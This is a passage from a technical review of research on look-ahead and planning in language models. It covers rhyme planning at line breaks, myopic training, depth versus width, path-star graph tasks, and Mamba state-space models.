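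Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B show no handoff. Patching the last word changes the rhyme across the layers, while patching the line break has almost no effect at any depth, so later layers still get the rhyme from "fright". When a researcher patches the last word in a late layer, the models write the new rhyme even though the line break still contains what it copied from the old word. This weakens the idea that the models read both places equally, because the copy at the line break can have only a small influence when it conflicts with the last word.

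In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the line break might still serve as a backup source of the rhyme. A direct test would be to stop the second line from attending to the last word of the first line and see whether the model can still rhyme. Nobody has reported this experiment on either model. Maar and colleagues blocked attention in this way in Gemma 3 27B and found that either position was enough by itself. That model normally gets the rhyme mainly from the line break, but it can use the last word instead.

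Ma and Rui leave open whether the model reads information from the line break as it writes, or whether the position matters only when a researcher inserts something into it. The blocking experiment also helps answer this question. With the last word blocked, Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well from the information it had put at the line break. This is good evidence that the model uses the line break even when nothing is patched into it.

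### The comma before the line break

Gemma 3 has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, so Ma and Rui could patch each one. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the comma had almost no effect at any layer, so the model doesn't simply store the rhyme on whichever token follows the rhyming word. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, so patching the line break in those models also patches the comma.

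A separate token is not enough to create a planning site. All four Gemma 3 models have a separate token, but the three smaller models don't use it for the rhyme.

### Five attention heads

Only attention can move information from the last word to the line break, so Ma and Rui searched layers 27 to 45 of Gemma 3 27B for the heads that do it. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, which suggested that several heads are involved.

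They next ranked the heads by how much of their attention goes from the line break to the last word. Three heads direct 95% to 99% of their attention there, and a second group, in layers 28 to 36, directs 35% to 55%. Patching only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. When they patched the top five together, 46% of continuations took the new rhyme, and adding more heads, up to ten, did not increase that share.

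A stricter method, two-stage path patching, isolates a single route through the network:

1. Run the model on the line ending in "fright", but replace the activation at that word with the one for "fear". Save what each chosen head then writes at the line break.
2. Run the model again on the unaltered "fright" line. Insert only the saved head outputs at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet.

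In the second run, the new rhyme can reach the output only through the chosen heads. With five heads, 57% of continuations used the new rhyme. Replacing the whole activation at the best single layer had produced 63%, so the five heads recovered about 90% of that effect. Three of the heads are in layer 28 and two in layer 30, just before the depth where the line break becomes effective.

Three controls support this account. Randomly chosen heads produced no new rhymes, and neither did a control set based on the comma. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward layers also had no effect, so attention carries the rhyme to the line break.

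The 90% figure is imprecise, and Ma and Rui's interval for it extends above 100%. The two prompts differ in a single word, so the simple patch and the stricter one should insert nearly the same head outputs. The difference between the simple patch's 46% and the stricter patch's 57% is therefore probably mostly chance, yet using the simple patch would lower the recovered share to 73%. The result also varied with the number of heads patched. Of the set sizes Ma and Rui tried, five heads gave the highest result, six to nine gave between 44% and 57%, and 15 gave only 32%.

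It's also unclear which of the five heads matter most. Patching the three that attend almost entirely to the last word had practically no effect, and the new rhymes appeared only when two other heads were patched as well. Those two may cause most of the effect, or the model may need several patched heads to outweigh the unpatched ones. Patching only those two would help to settle this, since a head's attention shows where it reads from but not what it writes.

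These heads carry the rhyme only as far as the line break. The two heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B work later in the text, carrying the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. Neither research group has traced the rhyme's whole route in one model.

### How much five couplets can show

At layer 33 of Gemma 3 27B, the rate of new rhymes ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Twenty continuations of the same line aren't independent, so Ma and Rui calculated the intervals for single layers by resampling whole pairs. This is better than treating all 100 continuations as independent, as the intervals in the table above do. But resampling five pairs can only reproduce the variation among those five. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, where every pair scored zero at the line break, the method gives an interval of 0 to 0.

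That is far too certain. Suppose a model used the line break in 45% of couplets and ignored it in the rest. The chance that five random couplets would all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.45)^5 \approx 0.05$$

The five pairs alone can't rule out that Gemma 3 12B uses the line break in a sizeable minority of poems. This is plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku for only about half of the poems they examined.

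Ma and Rui cross-checked this by steering the largest model in each family. They used ten rhyme families, with 100 lines each to compute the vectors and 20 new lines each to test them. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40, while the effect of steering at the last word dropped off around layer 30. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, only steering at the last word had an effect, so the evidence that these two models lack a line-break site is broader than five couplets. In a larger steering study, Maar and colleagues likewise found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

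Steering also has a weakness when researchers compare model families, because the same multiplier can disturb one model far more than another. Both groups multiplied their vectors by 1.5 in every model, but in *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) measured such vectors and found a length of 4.0 in a 1B Llama model and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Patching needs no multiplier, because it inserts an activation that the model itself produced. The agreement between the patching and steering results for Gemma 3 27B is stronger evidence than either result alone, because the patching result doesn't depend on the multiplier and the steering result doesn't depend on the five pairs.

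Ma and Rui report the controls with zeros and with a sentence about the weather only at the last word, in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. These controls rule out general damage producing new rhymes more than 17% of the time. The models differ at the line break, which has no matching control. General damage is still an unlikely explanation at the line break, because it would have to make the model produce one particular rhyme about two-thirds of the time, and not do so at the comma beside it.

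Ma and Rui don't state whether they used base or instruction-tuned models. Their prompt, which starts with "A rhyming couplet:", could suit either. Maar and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B has no open base version, so the model Ma and Rui used must have had further training. If the smaller Qwen3 models were base versions, part of the trend with size would be an effect of that training. This uncertainty matters less for the main finding, because Maar and colleagues could steer both versions of Gemma 3 27B at the line break.

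Every result here comes from rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui suggest testing prose, code and multi-step reasoning next. Maar and colleagues could steer the answers of Qwen and Llama models at a question mark, which is a reason to expect differences between tasks.

### Patching the line break in a smaller Gemma

In September 2026 Jacopin published a similar patching experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. He used four-line poems in which the third line opens a new rhyme, and compared pairs of poems that differ only in the last word of that line. He replaced the activation at the line break in every layer and let the model write the fourth line.

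Of 1,260 lines, 11 took the new rhyme, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a success rate of 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so the position contained information about the rhyming word. As in the larger models without a handoff, that information had no clear effect on the rhyme.

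The patch did affect the start of the line. The fourth line opened with the other poem's rhyming word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. Stronger interventions with transcoder features had a larger effect. When Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the line break, the model began its line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change. One steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still fit the poem's rhyme.

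An intervention at the line break can thus change the next word without changing any plan for the rhyme. This can't explain the result in Gemma 3 27B, because the prompts in that experiment already contained the first words of the second line. The patch had to influence a rhyme several tokens away, after words that the model had not generated.

The studies suggest that only the larger models in each Gemma generation have a line-break site. Gemma 2 has one at 9B but not at 2B, and Gemma 3 has one at 27B but apparently not at 12B. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model has one, because Gemma 2 9B is smaller than Gemma 3 12B. This comparison is loose, since the experiments differ in prompts and methods. Jacopin's transcoder and patching experiments used no model above 2.6 billion parameters, and he considers it an open question how small a model can be and still reproduce the full Claude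 result.

Nobody appears to have repeated the patching experiment on Gemma 3 27B with a larger set of couplets. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that effects on a future rhyme vary by model and position, but the paper's own experiments are about events in stories.

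## Small transformers trained with one factor changed at a time

Gemma 3 27B uses the line break for its rhymes and Gemma 3 12B apparently doesn't, but outsiders can't retrain either model with a single change to find out why. With small transformers, researchers can choose the training data and compare versions that differ in one respect. Experiments of this kind from 2024 to 2026 suggest that both depth and training data affect how far ahead a model looks, and that extra layers may not help unless the data lets the model learn to use them. None of the experiments involves couplets, and most test whether a model prepares information for later, which is a looser idea than planning a particular word.

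### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a model would store anything for later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position for later positions to use, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information turns out to be useful later.

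Suppose a model represents "night" at the line break after "She felt a sudden sense of fright". If this helps it predict only the last word of the second line, the model is pre-caching. But poets choose a line's opening words partly to reach the rhyme, so knowing the likely rhyme could also help the model predict the second line's first word, in which case the representation would be a breadcrumb.

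A breadcrumb can therefore still meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. In their task, a representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" immediately and "accountant" one token later. A model could learn this representation without ever sacrificing accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

### Myopic training

Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing how models learn. Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss. Attention carries information forward, so the computation at one position affects the loss there and at every later position. If we treat the parameters at each position *i* as a separate copy, $\theta_i$, the gradient has two parts:

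$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position *j*. The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second improves later predictions by changing earlier computations, and it is the signal that encourages pre-caching.

Myopic training drops the second sum. Later positions can still read earlier activations through attention, but their errors no longer change how the model computes those activations. The parameters $\tilde\theta$ of a fully trained myopic model satisfy

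$$\tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde{\theta},\ldots,\tilde{\theta},\theta)$$

Only the last entry, the current position, varies. The condition is met when no other parameters would predict better at the current position, given the results computed at the earlier positions. The proof that myopic training reaches such a point assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Neural network losses don't have this shape, so for these networks the method is an approximation.

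The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and a normal one. A large gap means the task requires pre-caching, and a small one means breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should clearly help. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It must output

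$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. It could compute all ten at that moment, which is hard to do in one layer. Or it could compute each sine when its number arrives and store it, even though that sine isn't needed for the output at that position.

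Two-layer transformers were trained on the same data, some normally and some myopically. The table gives their loss divided by *p*. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Type of training | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero. In the normally trained models, a linear probe could read the sine of the current number after the first layer. The sine has almost no linear relationship with the number, so the models must have computed it.

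Changing *p* also makes this a controlled test of training data. When *p* is 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The model still learned to store the sines. Evidently, it can be worth preparing information that the model rarely uses, at least when nothing else competes for its capacity.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 10 million problems. On problems that multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the normal model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. The researchers then padded the numbers with zeros, so that five-digit numbers took up ten digits. The normal model improved, which suggests that it used the extra positions for computation. With the padding, the myopic model's accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 39%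 to 5%.

### Small gaps on ordinary text

For natural text, they trained GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a version that couldn't read any earlier positions 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the normal model's benefit from context, mostly through breadcrumbs.

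The small difference fits the pattern expected from pre-caching. The myopic model did better at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, and fell behind as the text grew longer. However, preparing for later tokens seems to make the normal model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained another model that could use all its computation for the next token and had access to the normal model's earlier activations. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

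They next tested size with eight models from Pythia, a suite of open models made for studying training and scale. The models had 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and from 70 million upwards the gap grew with size. Planning also increased with size in Qwen3.

The Pythia result is less controlled than the one for GPT-2. The 10 million sequences were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so each run continued from a released checkpoint that had already been trained normally. Myopic training therefore had to replace whatever pre-caching the model had learned, and larger models may have had more to replace. The learning rate and batch size also varied with model size, although the normal and myopic runs at each size used the same settings.

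Wu and colleagues split the gradient at checkpoints from different stages of Pythia 410M's original training. The part for the next token was consistently larger than the part for later tokens, so preparing for the future was a secondary influence throughout, at least by this measure.

### A third reason for unused information

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (March 2026) added a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, a computation it learns because one position needs it also runs at positions that don't.

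Circuit sharing could explain why, in the couplet results, probes can partly read the rhyme at the line break in Gemma 3 12B even though patching that position has no effect. The model may have learned to copy sounds between words for another purpose, and may also copy them at the line break without using the result. Rofin and colleagues found a comparable case in a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. It represented squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, though less accurately than the relevant squares. Both circuit sharing and pre-caching contributed to these representations.

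They also showed that some mechanisms can't develop without pre-caching. In one toy task, the model reads random tokens and must then produce the token that most often followed "A". One attention layer has to mark each token that comes after an "A", and a second has to find the marked tokens. The marks are useless until the second layer reads them, and myopic models never learned the task. Copying a rhyme to the line break and reading it later also takes two steps of attention. If the copy didn't help predict the first words of the line, it too would need a training signal from later positions.

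For language, Rofin and colleagues trained tiny transformers on TinyStories, and myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues measured in a much larger model in 2024, so model size can't be the only thing that determines the gap.

The children's stories may be responsible, but the two groups also seem to have blocked the gradient in different places. Attention converts each earlier activation into keys, which determine how much attention it receives, and values, which are the information it passes on. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the weights that make this conversion. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the conversion, which would prevent later losses from training those weights. This stricter block should produce a larger gap on any text.

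Most grammatical information didn't depend on pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in the normal and myopic models. Information about a token's position in the original story, however, did depend on pre-caching. The researchers retrained the normal model with the same random seed and data order, and measured how each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of this position. The contribution from pre-caching started partway through training, which may be when a circuit that uses the information forms.

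Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places after the next one. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that mainly affected the next token. They take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning.

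The evidence for breadcrumbs is good, but it doesn't rule out planning, because a representation such as "accountant" can be both a breadcrumb and a plan. The test also averages over ordinary text, where few passages require planning. Features related to code and other formal text were more common at both extremes, where effects were mostly immediate or mostly later. Nainani and colleagues found planning when the same model wrote code but not when it wrote a couplet, so planning could easily go undetected in an average over all kinds of text.

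### Deep and shallow models on arithmetic

Myopic training changes the learning signal but not the architecture. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied the architecture while controlling the training data. They generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty comes from working out which quantities to calculate.

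In a simplified example, X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X and Y is X + 2, and the model has to find Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, skipping E because Y doesn't depend on it. The training solutions contain only necessary steps, in a valid order, so the model has to avoid E without seeing an explanation of why. The standard model, trained on solutions of up to 21 operations, was about 99% accurate on new problems of similar length and could also solve longer ones. Its solutions almost never included an unnecessary step.

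Ye and colleagues used six probes to find out how the model does this. Before the first step of the solution, they probed for whether a given quantity is necessary for the answer and whether one quantity depends on another. During the solution, they probed for whether the model has already calculated a quantity, what its value is, whether it could be calculated next, and whether it is both ready to be calculated and necessary for the answer.

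The probe for necessary quantities was right 99.6% of the time for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% of the time for problems with 32. The model also represented dependencies between quantities that were irrelevant to the question. When it wrote a step for an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually classified that quantity as necessary beforehand. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model identifies all the necessary quantities before it starts to write.

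The probe's accuracy doesn't establish when the model works out whether a quantity is necessary. To test a quantity, the researchers add its name to the end of the problem and read the activation after the name. The model processes those extra tokens, so it might work out the answer only when the name appears. Running the same probe on an untrained transformer showed that the ability comes from training, but not when the trained model uses it. The researchers didn't replace the activations to see whether the solution changed, so the result doesn't establish a planning site.

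To compare depth with width, they trained models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers, making the deeper models narrower to keep the number of parameters roughly the same. They made this comparison at two sizes, and the table shows the larger one. The last column is for problems with 32 operations, where the question comes after the description.

| Layers | Width | Average accuracy over all tests | Accuracy at 32 operations |
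|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 68.6% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 1,344 | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| 12 | 1,088 | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| 16 | 960 | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 832 | 94.7% | 90.9% |

A 20-layer model of the smaller size, 576 wide, averaged 94.0%. It easily beat the widest 4-layer model despite having about half as many parameters. For this task, parameter count alone is a poor guide to performance.

Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 layers, and the averages for 16 and 20 layers were nearly equal. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the rhyme studies, has 16 layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that very shallow models struggle, but weaker evidence that depth explains the differences between released models.

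The probes suggest why depth helps. Early layers could identify necessary quantities close to the one in the question, and later layers could identify those further back in the chain, so the model seems to trace dependencies layer by layer. Ye and colleagues note that a task with *t* steps doesn't necessarily need *t* layers, since one layer might carry out several steps. A model would also need less depth if its training solutions included the reasoning about what to calculate next.

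The researchers also tested a Llama-style transformer of the same size, and it performed about as well as the modified GPT-2 on the same kind of problems. Ordinary design differences between transformer families may therefore matter less than depth for this kind of task, though the researchers didn't repeat every experiment with both designs.

### When extra layers don't help

In April 2026, *The Depth Ceiling* reported a task where depth made no difference. The model reads a list of connections that form a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from a central node. Given the node at the end of one branch, it must name the first node on that branch. Every branch looks the same near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole path internally before it answers.

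The researchers trained a transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters on branches of a single length at a time. It learned branches of three nodes but not four. More layers, more attention heads or a wider residual stream didn't raise the limit. Among much larger language models fine-tuned on the same task, Qwen2.5 7B also stopped at three nodes, while Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached only five.

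Differences in training data help reconcile this with the arithmetic results. Ye and colleagues trained on problems of many lengths and deliberately included more short ones, so a model could learn one step of the search on easy problems and reuse it on harder ones. In the star task, the model gets no useful signal until it can trace an entire branch. *The Depth Ceiling* cites 2025 work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of lengths managed at least 15 steps.

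The two sets of graph experiments differ in more than their training mixture, but *The Depth Ceiling* includes a closer comparison. The researchers trained the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed them. Afterwards, it could solve graphs with two branches of up to six nodes without writing any steps. The same model was therefore capable of tracing longer paths than it had learned to trace from final answers alone. In a related result, language models fine-tuned directly on problems with six to eight steps stayed at chance, while models fine-tuned on five-step problems could solve some of the longer ones.

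Theory also suggests that capacity is not the main obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses transformers that write out a search one move at a time. Above a minimum depth, each additional layer can double how far ahead the model checks whether a node is reachable before it moves, so three more layers could extend a check of *r* connections to 8*r*. This result shows what a transformer could do with suitable parameters. The paper also proves that a model can learn the search, but that proof fixes the first layer and assumes a specially balanced set of training examples. According to the paper, trained large models probably search only approximately.

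*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared types of training data more directly. It compressed models' activations into a set of codes and measured how much information the codes contained about tokens further ahead. The amount fell steadily with distance in models trained on text from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths through graphs. The pattern was the same whether models were trained to predict only the next token or several tokens at once.

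The comparison supports the idea that models look further ahead when doing so helps them predict their training data. But a grammar and a path-finding task differ in vocabulary, structure and predictability as well as in the need for look-ahead. Like a probe, the method measures information but not its effect on what the model writes.

### Applying the results to large models

The experiments isolate single factors far better than comparisons between released models do, but most still changed more than one thing or left the comparison incomplete.

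| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-2 | Whether later losses trained earlier positions | Architecture and text | Texts of only 64 tokens |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia | Model size and type of training | Amount and source of text | Normal pretraining before the test |
| Rofin and colleagues, TinyStories | Whether later losses trained earlier positions | Architecture and text | Key and value weights also affected |
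| Ye and colleagues | Depth against width | Type of problem and approximate parameter count | Number of attention heads also changed |
| *The Depth Ceiling*, small transformer | Written steps or final answers only | Architecture and type of graph | Limited gains on graphs with more branches |

The artificial tasks also make look-ahead unusually useful. In the sine and star tasks, a model that doesn't do the required computation does little better than a trivial answer. In ordinary text, even a good rhyme affects only a few tokens in a small share of the training data, and the model has to learn thousands of other patterns with the same parameters. Wu and colleagues found a nearly total gap on sines but a small one on web text, so the answer can depend heavily on the data.

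Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, makes a similar objection to the arithmetic experiments. He calls the training and test problems "extremely unnatural" and criticizes the large claims that Ye and colleagues base on them. Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4, but they argue for a connection because GPT-4 makes similar mistakes on their problems. Similar mistakes are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, since different methods can fail on the same hard cases.

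The depth result is probably the most useful one for choosing what to test in larger models, because it separates two things that developers usually increase together. It doesn't predict where a model would store a rhyme. Finding the next necessary quantity requires a chain of deductions, while rhyming requires the model to remember one sound and choose a word that fits. A deeper model could be much better at such deductions without storing the rhyme at the line break.

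## Other training objectives and models that are not standard transformers

The open models in the rhyme studies are all transformers trained to predict the next token, so those studies can't show whether planning depends on that combination. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) varied both the architecture and the training objective on a small path-finding task. Transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed when trained to predict the next token, but some of the transformers succeeded when trained to predict several tokens at once.

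### A small graph with one hard choice

The task uses star-shaped graphs like those in *The Depth Ceiling*, called path-star graphs, but the model has to write the whole path to the goal instead of only its first node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model reads the nine connections in random order (9–1, 10–6, 8–2 and so on), followed by the start (4) and the goal (7). It then has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so memorizing them doesn't help.

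Only the step after 4 is hard. Node 4 connects to 9, 8 and 5, and the model can't pick the right one without finding where each arm ends. The easiest method is to work backwards from 7 to 2, from 2 to 8, and from 8 to 4. So the model must find the later nodes before it writes "8", much as a poet planning a rhyme chooses the start of a line to suit its end.

### Why teacher forcing can discourage planning

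Developers usually train language models by teacher forcing. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the correct previous tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In the example, it learns to predict "2" after seeing "4, 8". To do this, it only needs to find the connection that starts with 8 and copy the other end. The same lookup gives "7" after "2". Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

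After the model has learned the lookup, it can learn to plan only from the first choice. That choice depends on a chain of operations, and getting one of them wrong generally gives the wrong answer, so training doesn't reward partial progress. If the model has *C* candidate operations for each of *l* steps, it may have to search $C^l$ combinations, which is 100,000 for ten candidates and five steps.

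Teacher forcing differs from myopic training because errors on later tokens still adjust the computations at earlier positions. In this task, however, the later tokens soon become so easy to predict that they no longer produce useful errors.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Each training set had 200,000 graphs of a single shape. The models learned these graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, so they had learned to follow an arm but not to choose the right one.

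The task became easy even for models trained from scratch when they wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. The failure therefore wasn't due to an inability to follow connections.

The paper also tests teacherless training, which replaces the correct answer in the input with copies of a dummy token. The model then has to predict the whole path from the graph alone and can't use the lookup. Most models couldn't fit even the training data this way, but some learned to solve the easier graphs. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first for nodes near the goal, which suggests the model learned to work backwards.

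By Frydenlund's count, teacherless training worked in 5 of 15 experiments, and all 5 used GPT-2 models. Two very different architectures failed in the same way, which suggests that the objective can matter more than the architecture. But there is less evidence that a better objective helps every architecture, because Mamba still failed with teacherless training.

### Data format and the amount of supervision

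Frydenlund reproduced the failure and then changed how the graph appears in the prompt. He trained a six-layer transformer with ordinary teacher forcing, using 2 million examples for each number of arms. The table gives the share of 11 training runs that learned the task.

| Order of the connections | Position of the start and goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shuffled | After the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
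| All shuffled | Before the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each arm kept together | After the graph | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Each arm kept together | Before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same architecture and objective can thus fail completely or succeed every time, depending on the data format. Frydenlund also trained the model to predict only the first node after the centre. It still failed, even though there were no easy later tokens for it to learn instead. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation that the first node alone provides too little information to learn from.

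*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) showed in a much larger experiment that teacher forcing can work even in the original direction. Transformers trained on up to 50 million graphs, with the loss calculated on the graph description as well as the path, were more than 95% accurate on most graph shapes. Transformers trained on the same number of examples without loss on the graph description failed to learn the task.

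Many nodes appear in two connections, so predicting the graph description may teach a model to track how they connect. Whatever the reason, extra supervision elsewhere in the text can compensate for teacher forcing, which can make look-ahead very slow to learn. The earlier failure is therefore not a fixed limit on models that predict the next token.

Trainin and colleagues also trained a Mamba model. It learned more smoothly than the transformer, and in many layers its activations contained more information about each node's distance from the centre. It still needed many more examples than a diffusion model, which can generate the path in any order. Larger models needed fewer examples, but those that generated the path from left to right still needed more than those that could generate it in any order.

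Other changes to training can help. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), a model that learned to fill in masked tokens from the rest of the text solved the task reliably. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing but added subgoals from further along the path to the training text. This let models solve the task on longer graphs, though it made the plan explicit.

Multi-token objectives can also change the architecture slightly. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) notes that earlier methods add a transformer block for each extra token the model predicts, and proposes a lighter alternative. A multi-token objective does not always make a difference, as the comparison in *Internal Planning in Language Models* showed.

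Couplets may offer a similar shortcut during training, since the words just before "night" already make that word easy to guess. This could weaken the pressure to plan a rhyme. The comparison is limited because only one arm leads to the goal, while many openings can lead to a good rhyme, so a model that starts a line without a plan can often still finish it well.

### A line break in a running state

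A transformer can attend to "fright" throughout the second line, but a recurrent model cannot look back at a chosen position. It keeps only a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token.

Mamba is a kind of recurrent model called a selective state-space model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, describe its update in a form that simplifies to

$$h_t = a_t \circ h_{t-1} + b_t$$

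Here $h_t$ is one layer's state after token *t*, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The vector $a_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, and $b_t$ is what the layer adds. Both depend on the current token and the three before it, which the layer first combines in a short convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens). Expanding the formula gives

$$h_t = b_t + a_t \circ b_{t-1} + a_t \circ a_{t-1} \circ b_{t-2} + \cdots$$

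Each earlier token leaves its own term in the sum, and every later update rescales that term.

Ma and Rui's patch at the line break is informative in a transformer because the second line can still attend to the original "fright". In Mamba, the second line can use the first only through the states at the line break, apart from the few tokens still within reach of the convolution. Replacing those states with ones from the "fear" line would be close to changing the first line, so a new rhyme would be little evidence of planning.

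The state at the line break always carries whatever the model has kept from earlier, so a better patch would replace only the line break's own contribution, $b_t$, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Comparing this with the same patch at the last word would show which token's contribution matters more for the rhyme. A "line-break site" would then mean a place where information enters the state.

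### Information that arrives one token late

Even that patch could mislead, because of a delay that Wang and colleagues found in a small Mamba model. They studied how the model completes a repeated pair. For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a language model tends to continue with "Potter". By patching one path at a time, they found that the state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. The important information entered that state one token after "Potter", where the convolution combined both words of the pair.

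In a transformer, an attention head can read the information directly from "Potter". Wang and colleagues saw early signs of the same delay in Mamba on another task, and they don't know why it happens.

In a couplet, the token after "fright" is the line break, or a comma just before it. If Mamba routinely stores the last word one position late, a patch at the line break could change the rhyme even if the model isn't planning.

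Jiang and Zhang (2026) found in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* that Mamba's gate, which determines how strongly each token writes to the state, opens much wider at line breaks and at the start-of-text token in Wikipedia text. A useful control would place the same words before a line break in prose, where no rhyme is expected. If the line break stored just as much about the last word there, the storage wouldn't be specific to rhyming.

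Jiang and Zhang also show that results can depend on which part of a model is changed. In the second version of Mamba, they used a probe to find groups of channels, called heads, that respond strongly to the start of a text. Changing the gate that the probe reads altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats (the unit of the loss), while suppressing the same heads' output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Another set of heads, with only 13 of 254 in common, had at least as large an effect. A search for rhyme heads in Mamba could therefore find one set that matters and miss others.

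### Which tools and features carry over

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested several interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design. Probes worked well, and steering vectors also worked but often had smaller effects. The clearest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, a transformer with the same pretraining data. Steering changed the probability of the tested behaviours by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. If steering failed to change a rhyme in Mamba, it might therefore be because steering has a weaker effect on Mamba, not because the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

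Paulo and colleagues also added a vector directly to the running state. They computed the vector from the instructions to use French and to write in English, then added it once, just before RWKV began a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. This shows that a change at one position can affect a long stretch of text, as a rhyme experiment would require. But the choice of language affects every word, so the result doesn't show that the state can hold a plan for one particular word.

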